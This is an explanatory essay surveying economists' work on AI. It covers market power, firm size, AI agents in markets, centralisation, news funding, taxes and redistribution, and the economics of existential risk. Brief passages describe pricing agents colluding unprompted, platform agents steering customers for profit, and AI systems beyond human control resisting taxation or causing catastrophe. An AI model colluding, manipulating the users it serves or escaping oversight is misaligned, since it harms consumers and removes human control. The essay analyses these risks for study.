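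Catherine Tucker of MIT, who wrote the published comment on the study, argued in the Technology Policy Institute podcast *Monetizing AI* (2025) that the harm depends on how AI companies make money. In the late 1990s, people feared that Microsoft would charge firms such as Disney large sums for a prominent place in its web browser. Instead, advertising paid for much of the web, and publishing online became cheap. If advertising paid for AI too, a monopolist would have no subscription price to raise. Tucker's objection applies mainly to AI that consumers use, whereas Athey and Scott Morton study AI that businesses buy.

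Tucker's other objection is stronger. She said that predictions from two years earlier about how hard it would be to enter the AI market had proved completely wrong, and that there was little sign of large network effects or economies of scale. Athey and Scott Morton themselves mention that the arrival of the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how hard it is to stop others from catching up quickly. Competition between model developers limits what they can charge, but it would not lower the price of chips if one company controlled the chip supply.

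### Which countries gain

The model illustrates part of the agenda's challenge of geoeconomics. In the 2024 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose tracking the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports relative to its imports, as one indicator. If every importing country in the example moved its office workers to farms, the world price of food would fall. With a 20 percent fall, AI at $40 would harm workers as much as AI at $50 does in the table. Countries that export office work face a more direct threat, because AI could replace the services they sell. Athey and Scott Morton give call centres as an example.

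A country does better if it owns a profitable part of the AI industry and the profits circulate widely at home. The model may therefore also fit a country that produces its own AI if the profits go to a few owners. Other countries can bargain with assets such as data, talent or access to their financial systems. Small countries may have fewer suppliers to choose from than there are AI companies, since not every company will adapt its products to a small market.

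Dependence can also grow over time. In the example, the supplier can't charge more than $50 because businesses could go back to hiring workers. If nobody had done office work for ten years and retraining added $30 to the cost of each job, the limit would rise to $80. A supplier controlled by a hostile government might also care more about weakening the country than about profit. AI models that anyone can download and run offer some protection, though governments may restrict them for security reasons. The study raises these as research questions and does not estimate the size of the effects.

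### Why firms exist

Market power also depends on how large firms become. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when an entrepreneur could buy every service on the market. He answered that using markets is costly, because somebody has to find suppliers, negotiate, write contracts and check the work. Firms avoid these transaction costs by employing people, but managing employees is costly too, so firms stop growing when doing one more task themselves would cost more than buying it.

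In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that AI agents could do most of this searching, negotiating and checking very cheaply. Suppose the insurance office from earlier sections needs reports on damaged cars. It can employ an assessor or buy each report from another firm.

| Cost per report | Employ an assessor | Buy from another firm |
|---|---|---|
| The work itself | $65 | $60 |
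| Management or transaction costs | $15 | $30 |
| Total before agents | $80 | $90 |
| Total if agents cut only transaction costs, by 90% | $80 | $63 |
| Total if agents cut only management costs, by 90% | $66.50 | $90 |
| Total if agents cut both by 90% | $66.50 | $63 |

In Coase's theory, firms tend to be smaller when transactions are cheaper and larger when management is cheaper. If both costs fall almost to zero, the theory no longer predicts much about firm size, which then depends on differences in the cost of the work itself.

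Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, give reasons to expect very large firms. People can pass on only so much information, and most need some supervision to keep them from shirking. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can in principle design them not to shirk. Agents also produce data as they work, which their firm can use to improve them all at once. The largest firm might therefore have the lowest costs and use its agents' skills to enter other industries.

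In another chapter of the TAI volume, which Agrawal and colleagues summarise in their introduction, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs instead expect large companies to lose some of their advantage when any start-up can rent the best AI. A firm's advantage would then come from its data, relationships and physical assets. A bank with decades of customer records might grow, while a large consulting firm might lose work to small rivals.

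Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, doubts that either change will come quickly. Even if agents understand their instructions and try to follow them, he argues, an agent buying parts for a carmaker would still need information from employees, who may hide it to protect their jobs. An agent might also draft a 20,000-page contract covering more possibilities than any human could understand, and Bryan asks who would sign it and whether that person should be liable. He expects the largest gains, as with electric motors in factories, to come only after organisations and laws have changed, perhaps many years after the technology is ready. His argument does not settle the direction of the change.

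### When every buyer and seller has an agent

Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to spread first in markets where people already use human agents or large matching platforms, such as housing and recruitment. Selling a house is easier to delegate than buying one because a seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about dozens of things and be unable to list them all.

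An agent can compare thousands of offers, spot a phone contract that doesn't suit its user, and begin negotiating over a holiday home eighteen months ahead. But not everyone wants to save this effort. In slides for the conference, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) cite an essay by the novelist Kurt Vonnegut about buying envelopes as a case where the errand is part of the pleasure.

Much depends on who controls the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring themselves from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends its customers much as a bowling alley lends shoes. A platform's agent is convenient and works well with the platform's own data, but it may steer customers towards whatever earns the platform most. People's own agents should be more loyal, but platforms can slow them down or block them. (Andrey Fradkin, one of the five economists who wrote the study,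 works for Amazon.)

In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, Rothschild expects agents that consumers control to win eventually, but he doubts they will be today's agents, which click through websites designed for people. *The Agentic Economy* (2026), which he co-wrote, describes a market in which each consumer's agent deals directly with businesses' agents. He warns, however, that platforms could keep their power by preventing outside agents from communicating with theirs. He also thinks researchers should compare agents with real shoppers, who make many mistakes, rather than with a perfect shopper.

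An agent's mistake matters more if many other agents make it too. If some agents buy too much coffee and others too little, the errors cancel out. If a popular agent favours one brand because the brand's maker has learned how to influence the agent, the price of that brand no longer reflects what people want. Hadfield and Koh point out that this would make prices less informative.

Agents can also overwhelm a market. Shahidi and colleagues cite evidence that software which improves applicants' CVs makes them more likely to be hired. But suppose 100 people each send 5 applications for 100 jobs, so each employer receives 5 on average. If agents send an application from everyone to every job, each employer receives 100, and there are still only 100 jobs. Each applicant has a good reason to use an agent, but together they make it harder for employers to find the right person. In June 2025 the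 New York Times reported that employers were already "buried" in AI-generated CVs.

A small charge for each application would discourage the least serious ones. A more ambitious solution is the deferred acceptance algorithm, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Applicants apply to their first choice, and each employer provisionally keeps the best candidates and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants apply to their next choice, and employers may drop a candidate for a better one. When no applications are left, no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to their current matches. Few markets use this algorithm because people would have to rank very many options. AI agents could produce these rankings from a conversation, but the quality of a ranking would depend on how well the agent understood the person.

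Bargaining has a similar problem. It often helps to send a negotiator who is less eager for a deal than you are, but if both sides do this, they can lose a deal that would benefit both. Suppose a car is worth $12,000 to the buyer and $10,000 to the seller, so a sale would create $2,000 of value. If each tells an AI agent to walk away unless it secures $1,500 of this, there is no sale. Hadfield and Koh warn of such a "race to the bottom" because people can choose an AI agent's goals much more freely than a human negotiator's.

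Agents that set prices may also collude without anyone telling them to. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which separate pricing programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, and a study that found the same in a real market. One explanation is that the programs stop experimenting too soon. For example, two shops' programs might both charge $10 and never try $9 long enough to learn that it would attract more customers. Competition law is poorly suited to this because it usually requires an agreement between people. The seller of the software could make collusion a hidden selling point, since shops would pay more for agents that keep prices high.

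Easier searching does not guarantee low prices either. Shops still charged different prices for the same product after the internet arrived, although many economists had expected those differences to disappear. Shahidi and colleagues expect sellers to respond to agents with more complicated prices, and they conclude that the overall effect on welfare is an empirical question.

### Hayek and the knowledge of the centre

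Inside Coase's firm, managers decide who does what, and a very large firm resembles a small planned economy. The best-known argument against planning a whole economy comes from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 article *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. Hayek argued that no central authority could gather the scattered and incomplete information that people use to make decisions. Markets work without anyone gathering it. If tin becomes scarce, for example, its price rises and people use less of it without knowing why.

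Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens the case for decentralized decisions in two ways. It can record knowledge that once existed only in people's heads, so that others can own and use it. It also lets decision makers process much more information. In their model, the right to decide should stay close to the relevant knowledge, so if that knowledge can move to head office, the decisions may move there too.

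In an invented example, a shop in a chain earns 100 a day without any special knowledge. This rises by 40 if the manager, who knows the local customers, decides what to stock, or by 15 if head office, which can coordinate deliveries across shops, decides instead.

| | Manager decides | Head office decides |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 140 | 115 |
| AI gives head office 80% of the manager's knowledge | 140 | 147 |
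| Half of that knowledge goes out of date | 140 | 131 |
| AI also doubles the gains from coordination | 140 | 146 |

The second and last rows show the two effects that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they report that early evidence largely supports this. Goldfarb accepts in his comment, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, that AI may centralise power in this way. But Firooz (2026), a draft working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, predicts that industries will probably become less concentrated if more firms adopt AI, because small firms that start using it take customers from large ones. This prediction comes from a calibrated model, so it shows that the trend could reverse as AI spreads but does not refute the early evidence.

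The third row is the strongest remaining argument for Hayek's view. He was writing about knowledge "of the kind which by its nature cannot enter into statistics", as Acemoglu quotes him in an essay in the Khaleej Times. AI can turn much more of this knowledge into data than a statistician could, for instance by transcribing every conversation with a customer. But customers change, so somebody has to keep learning about them, and a manager who no longer makes decisions has little reason to. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge this problem, noting that centralisation can weaken people's incentives to invest in their own skills. Sensors and customer surveys could supply some of what the manager used to learn.

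People may also have reasons to hide what they know. A manager will not report an easy way to sell more if they expect head office to respond by raising the sales target. Shahidi and colleagues expect consumers' agents to also withhold information to get better prices. Greater processing power doesn't solve this, because the computer never receives the withheld information.

Some knowledge doesn't exist until people act. *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, from Knowledge Problem, a newsletter in Hayek's tradition, distinguishes knowledge from information and describes market outcomes as the result of people making choices. Nobody knows whether a town wants a Vietnamese restaurant until somebody opens one. A central planner could run experiments too, but would probably try fewer odd ideas than thousands of people risking their own money.

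Hayek's argument is also much stronger for a whole economy than for a firm. The chain's head office can look up what flour, vans and shop assistants cost because other firms and households are bidding for them. A planner who replaced every market would have to calculate these values without market prices. Agrawal and colleagues write in their introduction that AI could make central decisions more efficient than markets "for the first time in history", but a model of who should decide in a firm supports that claim only weakly. AI can also help local decision-makers. If the shop manager used it to coordinate with other shops and gained 15, local control would be worth 155, more than any figure in the head office column.

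Many people would object to central control even if it were more efficient. Hayek's polemic *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) warned of the political dangers of planning, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig likewise warn that concentrated economic power can lead to concentrated political power. A shop manager who dislikes head office can look for another employer, but would have nowhere else to go if one planner ran everything. Acemoglu, writing for Project Syndicate in 2023, warned that a few technology companies could centralise information even in a market economy. Defending markets would therefore not be enough to keep decisions dispersed.

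### Who pays for new information

A central planner, a market and an AI model all need new information, and somebody has to pay for it. In 1980 Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described a paradox in financial markets. An investor who spends $1,000 researching a company hopes to profit from knowing more than others. If share prices instantly reflected everything anyone knew, the research would earn nothing, so nobody would do it and prices couldn't reflect what it would have found.

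Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, apply similar reasoning to news. In their model, producers choose between truthful and untruthful content and earn money from visits to their sites. Readers differ in how well they can tell the two kinds of content apart. AI makes information easier to process and pass on, but can also take visits away from producers, make falsehoods cheaper to produce and change how well readers recognise them.

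Suppose a newspaper and another site each earn 15 cents per visit. The newspaper's investigation attracts 100,000 visits, while the other site's invented story attracts 10,000. Then 40 percent of each story's readers read an AI summary instead of visiting. AI also saves the reporter a little time and the writer of the invented story a lot.

| | Investigation | Invented story |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue before AI | $15,000 | $1,500 |
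| Cost before AI | $10,000 | $500 |
| Profit before AI | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Revenue with AI | $9,000 | $900 |
| Cost with AI | $9,500 | $50 |
| Profit with AI | −$500 | $850 |

Suppose AI summaries take the same share of visits from an investigated news story and a false one that costs less to produce. If only the investigated story becomes unprofitable, the newspaper stops investigating, and the AI has no true story to summarise. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet find that, without adequate regulation, the amount of truthful information may fall while the share of misinformation rises, and polarisation may get worse.

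*Discussion of “The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem”* (Li, 2025) describes the model as weighing AI's gains in combining and transmitting information against its losses in producing it. The gains could outweigh the losses. If AI cut the cost of the investigation to $5,000, for example by searching court records, the newspaper would make $4,000 even with fewer visits. AI could also make invented stories less profitable by warning readers about them. The danger is greatest for information that AI can copy but not collect, such as what a source will tell only a reporter they trust.

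Stiglitz told Fortune (2026) that the problem arises when governments do not force AI companies to pay for the material they take from publishers. Publishers have begun to demand payment. The New York Times sued Microsoft in December 2023, and the internet company Cloudflare introduced a service in 2025 that lets websites charge AI programs for each visit. The right charge depends on how often an AI company opens the page. The newspaper in the example needs a little over $500 to make its investigation profitable again. If an AI company copies the story once and uses it to answer 40,000 readers, the newspaper must charge over $500 for that visit. If the company's software opens the page again for each reader, just over a cent per visit is enough.

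AI companies also need reliable information, so they have some reason to pay for it even if no law requires them to. In a July 2026 opinion article, *AI and the Future of Humanity's Knowledge*, Stiglitz and Ventura Bolet describe the old system of newspapers, books and experts as slow, imperfect and unequal, but say its incentives sustained the production of knowledge. A single dominant AI company would have a strong interest in keeping its sources in business, but could also use its power to pay them very little. If there were ten companies, each would prefer that the other nine paid. Competition would protect the workers in the importing country from a monopolist's prices but make voluntary payment for news less likely. The case for enforceable intellectual property rights is therefore stronger in a competitive AI market.

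## Taxes, transfers and purpose when wages shrink

If AI shifts income from workers to the owners of capital, governments could lose revenue, because most of them tax wages more heavily than anything else. The average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, raises about half of its tax revenue from labour and another 30 percent from consumption, according to the economics column *Free Exchange*. The United States has no national consumption tax and so depends even more on labour. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, put all US taxes at about 25 percent of GDP. The economist Alex Tabarrok, in the Marginal Revolution blog post *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), puts federal payroll taxes at about 6 percent of GDP, which is roughly a quarter of that total. Payroll taxes fall on wages, as does much of the income tax.

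Suppose a country taxes wages at 30 percent and income from capital at 15 percent.

| Labour share | GDP | Revenue as a share of GDP | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 24.0% | 24.0 |
| 50% | 105 | 22.5% | 23.6 |
| 45% | 132 | 21.8% | 28.7 |

Revenue falls as a share of GDP in the second and third rows, but the government has less money only in the second, where AI replaces workers without raising output much. Even in the third row, the extra revenue may not cover the cost of supporting people who have lost their jobs.

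Jobs also give people access to insurance. Many Americans get health insurance through an employer. Unemployment benefits go to people who have worked recently, so a graduate who never finds a first job doesn't qualify for them.

### From taxing wages to taxing consumption

Korinek and Lockwood divide the problem into two stages. In the first, people earn little from work but still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems use a growing share of that output for their own purposes.

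Raising tax rates on wages would not be enough in the first stage. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most that a tax on labour can raise, as a share of GDP, is

maximum revenue = s ÷ (1 + ε × s)

Here s is the labour share, and ε measures how strongly people cut their working hours when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46 percent of GDP when the labour share is 60 percent, but only 10 percent of GDP when the labour share is 10 percent. Below a labour share of about 29 percent, no tax on wages could pay for the US government at its present size. Restrepo expects the labour share to approach zero in the long run.

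A consumption tax applies to spending, whatever the source of the money. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. If consumption is taxed at 25 percent, someone with $100,000 in savings and $100,000 in future wages can buy goods worth $160,000 and pay $40,000 in tax. A 20 percent tax on both the savings and the wages would have the same result.

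A consumption tax doesn't discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later, but a tax on the normal return to capital does. A dollar saved at an annual return of 5 percent grows to $4.32 in thirty years, but to only $2.81 if the government takes 30 percent of the return each year. A consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5 percent to replace all current US taxes.

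In the model's limiting case, where nobody works, a higher consumption tax is always better, because the government can share the proceeds equally and so erase differences in inherited wealth without discouraging saving. In practice, people would evade a very high tax or do more for themselves instead of buying goods. A tax on dishwashers, for example, makes washing up by hand more attractive. Korinek and Lockwood therefore suggest taxing some goods more than others and, if consumption taxes can't be raised any further, taxing capital income as well.

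Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, doubts that such fine-tuning is worth the trouble, since modest rates would raise plenty of money in a very rich economy. He also thinks the shift is less radical than it sounds, because most rich countries already have a value-added tax (VAT). A sudden change would still be hard on pensioners, who paid income tax while saving and would be taxed again when they spent their savings.

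### Taxing AI systems that own the economy

In the second stage, taxing human consumption raises too little. AI systems, or a few owners who already have everything they want, reinvest almost all of the output. Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's problem to deciding how much to harvest from a growing tree:

people's consumption this year = τ × G × K

AI capital next year = (1 − τ) × G × K

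K is the stock of AI capital, G is the factor by which it grows each year before tax, and τ is the tax rate. A higher rate gives people more now and less later. Suppose that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, and that people value satisfaction next year at β times the same satisfaction today. The best tax rate is then

τ = 1 − β

If β is 0.96, a common estimate, the best tax rate is 4 percent. More patient people should choose a lower rate, but the productivity of AI does not affect the choice. More productive AI raises future consumption by the same percentage at every tax rate. Because satisfaction is the logarithm of consumption, this adds the same amount of satisfaction at every rate.

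This result depends on assuming logarithmic utility. Korinek and Lockwood give a more general formula in a footnote, τ = 1 − β^σ × G^(σ−1), where σ measures how willing people are to move consumption between years. Logarithmic utility corresponds to a σ of 1, but Korinek and Lockwood describe values below 1 as the most relevant in practice.

| Yearly growth of AI capital before tax | Best rate if σ = 1 | Best rate if σ = 0.5 |
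|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 4% |
| 20% | 4% | 11% |
| 50% | 4% | 20% |

With the lower value, people who expect to be far richer in the near future want to consume more of that wealth now, so faster growth justifies a higher tax. The right tax rate always depends on how patient people are, and it also depends on productivity except in a special case.

Even a 4 percent tax is heavier than it seems, because it applies to the whole stock of capital and not just to the profits. The tax takes about a quarter of the growth if the stock grows by 20 percent a year, and more than four fifths if it grows by 5 percent.

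Weinzierl asks why AI systems beyond human control would let anyone tax them. The model doesn't explain this, because the AI systems in it neither resist taxation nor hide their capital. If people are still in control, he sees little reason to avoid capital taxes, which most countries already have and which may help the public accept the economic system as legitimate.

### Robots, computing and windfall profits

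Several proposals would tax AI more directly. Korinek and Lockwood analyse what such taxes distort but say little about avoidance, so the last column lists plausible ways to avoid them.

| Tax on | What it distorts | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Robots that businesses own | Investment in robots | Calling a robot an ordinary machine |
| Computing hardware | Investment in data centres | Using data centres abroad |
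| AI services for consumers | What consumers buy | Running a free model at home, or claiming business use |
| Windfall profits | Nothing in theory, risky investment in practice | Moving profits to a low-tax country |

Taxing AI that businesses use can be wasteful. In the insurance office from the first section, software does four tasks for $20 each that clerks would do for $30 each. A 60 percent tax would raise the software's price to $32, so the office would go back to clerks. A claim would cost $300 instead of $260, and the government would collect nothing from the tax. Korinek and Lockwood therefore recommend taxing AI services only when consumers buy them, as a VAT does, and leaving taxes on computing and robots mainly for the second stage.

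Korinek and Stiglitz argue that taxing technologies that replace workers can encourage companies to develop technologies that help workers instead. But this stops working once labour has lost most of its value.

A tax on windfall profits is the most attractive in theory, because it takes only what investors did not need to invest. But such profits are hard to recognise. Suppose an investor puts $1 billion into each of ten AI companies. Nine fail, and the tenth returns $12 billion. The investor has made $2 billion overall, although the $11 billion profit on the tenth company looks like a windfall. A 50 percent tax on that profit alone would take $5.5 billion and turn the investor's gain into a loss. If the investor could deduct the losses on the other nine, the tax would be $1 billion. Governments could also buy shares in AI companies. The shares would pay more if AI turned out to be more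 profitable, and buying them would not discourage investment.

### How much redistribution would be necessary?

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, workers' total pay hardly changes, because labour's share of GDP falls from 60 to 45 percent but GDP is 32 percent larger than it would have been without AI (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60). Capital income rises from 40 to about 73 percent of what GDP would have been without AI, an increase of roughly 80 percent.

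Tabarrok makes the same point more generally. Compared with an economy that grows by 2 percent a year with a labour share of 60 percent, the transfer that workers as a group need after ten years of growth at rate g is

transfer as a share of GDP = 60% × (1.02 ÷ (1 + g))¹⁰ − new labour share

The labour share can fall to about 45 percent before workers need any transfer if growth is 5 percent, and to 28 percent if growth is 10 percent. Marginal Revolution applies this to three views of AI.

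| View | Growth | Labour share | Transfer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical economist | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% of GDP |
| Optimistic economist | 4.1% | 51.4% | None |
| Technology optimist | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% of GDP |

He concludes that redistribution may be quite manageable even if labour gets less than a quarter of GDP. He is right that the labour share alone is a poor guide to how much compensation workers need. When he extended Korinek and colleagues' scenarios to ten years, workers as a group needed a net transfer only in the modest one.

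But the total includes large losses for some workers. Tabarrok (2026) acknowledges in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* that restoring the pay of cognitive occupations in the extreme scenario would take about 9 percent of GDP. That is more than a third of the share of GDP that all US taxes raise today. A little over a third of the gain to capital owners would cover it, but Korinek and colleagues argue that compensation for technological change has never been this large.

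Tabarrok has three replies. The first is that much of the adjustment happens without anyone losing a job, as when an accountant retires and a young person trains as a nurse instead. He admits that this would do little by 2030.

The second is that governments could tax labour less and consumption more. With a labour share of 45 percent, he calculates, each dollar of tax shifted leaves workers 55 cents better off, so shifting 5 percent of GDP would give them 2.75 percent of GDP. This is less than a third of the 9 percent, and some of it would go to electricians and builders, whose wages have risen by a third. People without jobs would get no tax cut and would pay higher prices, though Tabarrok accepts that they would need separate payments. There would also be less labour tax to cut. In the technology optimist's case, workers need 5.3 percent of GDP, but payroll taxes would raise only about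 2.3 percent if they shrank in line with wages.

His third reply is that governments have moved large sums before. US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and Britain paid slaveowners roughly 5 percent of GDP when it abolished slavery. The US benefits were temporary and Britain made a single settlement, whereas displaced workers might need 9 percent of GDP every year. His argument shows that an economy could afford to compensate workers, but it is much weaker evidence that the money would reach the right people.

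### Anthropic's framework and other proposals

Anthropic (2026) published an *Economic Policy Framework* in June that ties its proposals for the United States mainly to the unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for everyone, insurance against a fall in wages, tax credits for firms that keep their workers and move them into different roles when adopting AI |
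| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically, payments to people whose benefits have run out, rules that slow displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, paid for by new taxes |

The investment accounts would build on those the government already opens for newborns, and shares in AI companies could help fund them. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts would grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon. At a return of 7 percent, $1,000 becomes about $3,400 in 18 years. The evidence for wage insurance is mixed, with encouraging results from the United States and weaker ones from Canada and Germany. The evidence for longer unemployment benefits is stronger. In the last two US recessions, they helped families keep spending and did little to discourage people from looking for work. In the pandemic, however, many states took months to set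 up the emergency extensions.

Anthropic is least definite about the highest level. Its candidates are a basic income, public investment funds, and taxes on capital gains, consumption or AI use, but it does not yet advocate any of them. The technology publication Gizmodo called this "a concept of a plan" in a headline.

A more serious weakness is that Anthropic bases its thresholds on unemployment. At the 11.9 percent unemployment in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, governments following these thresholds would lengthen benefits but introduce no new taxes, even though nearly all of the gain from AI goes to capital. If wages in that scenario adjusted immediately, cognitive workers would lose 42 percent of their pay with hardly any unemployment. Anthropic also advises governments to watch wages and the labour share, but sets no thresholds for them. Its list of possible taxes omits one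 on windfall profits, which by Korinek and Lockwood's reasoning a government could introduce at any stage.

A universal basic income would reach people whom unemployment benefits miss. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, estimated that $1,000 a month for every American would use up almost all federal revenue. They suggest starting with a small payment that grows in line with non-labour income. In the extreme scenario, the payment would be about 80 percent larger in 2030 than without AI. Weinzierl doubts that a basic income would keep a society healthy if most people stopped working. He would rather subsidise work, including meaningful activities that earn nothing today.

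### Purpose without paid work

That disagreement is partly about what people get from a job besides money. Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, distinguishes satisfaction with life from a sense that life has meaning. Satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, both within and between countries. An extra $10,000 a year therefore raises satisfaction about eight times as much for someone with an income of $20,000 as for someone with $200,000, so the benefits of AI depend heavily on who gets them.

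Income adds much less to people's sense of meaning. In a survey of 132 countries, people in poorer countries were more likely to say that their lives had an important purpose, largely because they were more religious. In Japan, a sense of purpose was more closely linked to volunteering and community life than to income. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School, Stevenson concludes that most American workers do not get their sense of meaning from their jobs. She points out that workers on low incomes report a greater sense of purpose after they retire. This is better evidence than comparisons between countries, which can't show whether meaning comes from jobs because people in poor countries work too.

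She also draws on the history of housework. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners at first raised standards of cleanliness instead of freeing women's time, and in 1965 American mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework. As the work became less necessary, many women felt that their lives lacked purpose. Many later found it in paid jobs, but those might not be available after AI, so the precedent is only partly reassuring. Marinescu, in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, adds that women's life satisfaction fell over the following decades even as their incomes rose, perhaps because society now expected them to succeed both at work and at home. She thinks governments can replace lost income more easily than lost meaning, and cites evidence that losing a job raises the risk of death.

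Korinek and Juelfs contrast the unemployed with the retired. Neither group has paid work, yet people of working age dread unemployment, while retirement makes people happier on average. Society tells retired people that they have earned their rest, and it provides customs and institutions to suit them. Korinek and Juelfs hope that society could come to see the end of work in the same way. But most retirees have decades of work behind them and friends of the same age who are free during the day. A 25-year-old who has never had a job, and whose friends all have one, is much more like an unemployed person than a retired one.

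### When work deserves a subsidy

Korinek and Juelfs argue that enjoying a job is no reason for the government to subsidise it. Someone who values the work enough will do it for nothing, provided they have another income. A subsidy is justified only if the work benefits other people in ways that the wage doesn't reflect, or if the worker underestimates its benefits. In simplified form,

subsidy per hour = benefit to others + (true benefit to the worker − benefit the worker expects)

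The benefits here exclude pay. Suppose a café job gives a man company and routine worth $9 an hour to him, but he expects them to be worth only $6. His work also makes the neighbourhood friendlier, which is worth $2 an hour to other people. The right subsidy is $5 an hour, which is the $3 of benefit he overlooks plus the $2 that goes to others. If he overestimated the benefits instead, or if his commute added to traffic jams, the formula could give a tax.

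Without such effects, the people who produce least and enjoy their jobs least should stop working first. Many welfare systems do the opposite and make people with low earning power work in return for benefits. Unconditional payments would also help those who stay in work, because employers would have to offer higher wages or better conditions to keep them.

Nobody has good estimates of the numbers in the formula, and people disagree about which benefits of work should count. Clubs or volunteering may also provide company and routine more cheaply. Korinek and Juelfs therefore expect unconditional payments to be better in the long run, though they would consider supporting jobs during the transition. The evidence fits this order fairly well. Evidence that losing a job harms people comes from societies where most adults work, so it supports Weinzierl's subsidies while that remains true, but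 it is a poor guide to a society where hardly anyone works.

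## Weighing growth against catastrophic risk

All the gains from AI described so far depend on avoiding a catastrophe. In his study for the TAI volume, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), Chad Jones describes two ways AI might cause one. Someone could use AI to design a virus far deadlier than smallpox, or people could lose control of systems more capable than themselves. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Economists have a standard way to put a monetary value on dangers, but they developed it for much smaller ones.

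### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 100,000 people regularly drive a road with a dangerous bend, and each would pay $100 for a crash barrier that lowers their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. It is the sum of what many people would pay to avoid a small risk, not an amount for which anyone would agree to die.

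US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million or more. At $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than US GDP per head of about $85,000. That amount is less surprising given that it protects perhaps 40 years of life. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of GDP per head.

Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent and cost the United States nearly 4 percent of GDP as people limited their activity. He admits that nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount. People who stayed at home also protected themselves directly, whereas one person's contribution to AI safety would hardly change their own risk.

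### How much risk is faster growth worth?

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) asks when people should continue the rapid development of AI and when they should stop, given that it could both speed up growth and cause human extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists often describe a person's well-being in a year with the formula

u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ) ÷ (1 − θ)

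Here c is consumption, and ū sets the value of being alive. If θ is 1, the formula becomes logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If θ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

An example with round numbers shows how much this matters. A person has 40 years left to live, and each year of life at today's consumption is worth 4.5 times that consumption. The remaining years are worth 180 times this person's current annual consumption, or about $10 million for an average American. Consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI and by 10 percent with it, but AI first brings a one-time risk of killing everyone. The table shows the largest risk this person should accept, ignoring future generations and giving every year equal weight.

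| Value of each doubling of consumption | AI only speeds up growth | AI also adds 10 years of life |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the last (θ = 1) | 25% | 44% |
| Half of the last (θ = 2) | 8% | 27% |
| A quarter of the last (θ = 3) | 4% | 23% |

If θ is 2, even unlimited consumption from the first day would justify a risk of only about 13 percent. Someone who is already comfortable gains little from becoming a thousand times richer but would lose everything by dying. Longer lives can justify more risk because an extra year of life is worth about as much as a year lost to catastrophe. The earlier paper found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality, a result Jones describes as surprising.

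People would disagree about the right choice even if they agreed on all the facts. With θ at 2, someone with only 10 years left would accept a 55 percent risk in exchange for 10 more years, which is twice the risk the person in the table would accept. But everyone faces the same extinction risk, so the old and the young can't each choose their own level.

*‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, an online summary that adds to the model, shows that growth from other sources weakens the case for accepting a high risk. If consumption would grow by 4 percent a year without AI, the 8 percent in the table falls to 5 percent. In the summary's example, with θ at 2 and no gain in lifespan, pausing for five years to work on safety is worthwhile if it reduces a 5 percent risk to less than 3.7 percent. A pause would be harder to justify for people who might die before AI could extend their lives.

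### How much to spend on safety

The later study takes the development of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. In the March 2025 draft, a society spends a share s of its income on safety every year for T years, after which AI either kills everyone or does not. In simplified notation, the risk that remains is

remaining risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(T × s)]

| Input | Main value | Range in simulations |
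|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could remove (φ) | 50% | 0–100% |
| Part of that share that one whole year's GDP would remove (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives (T) | 10 | 5–20 |

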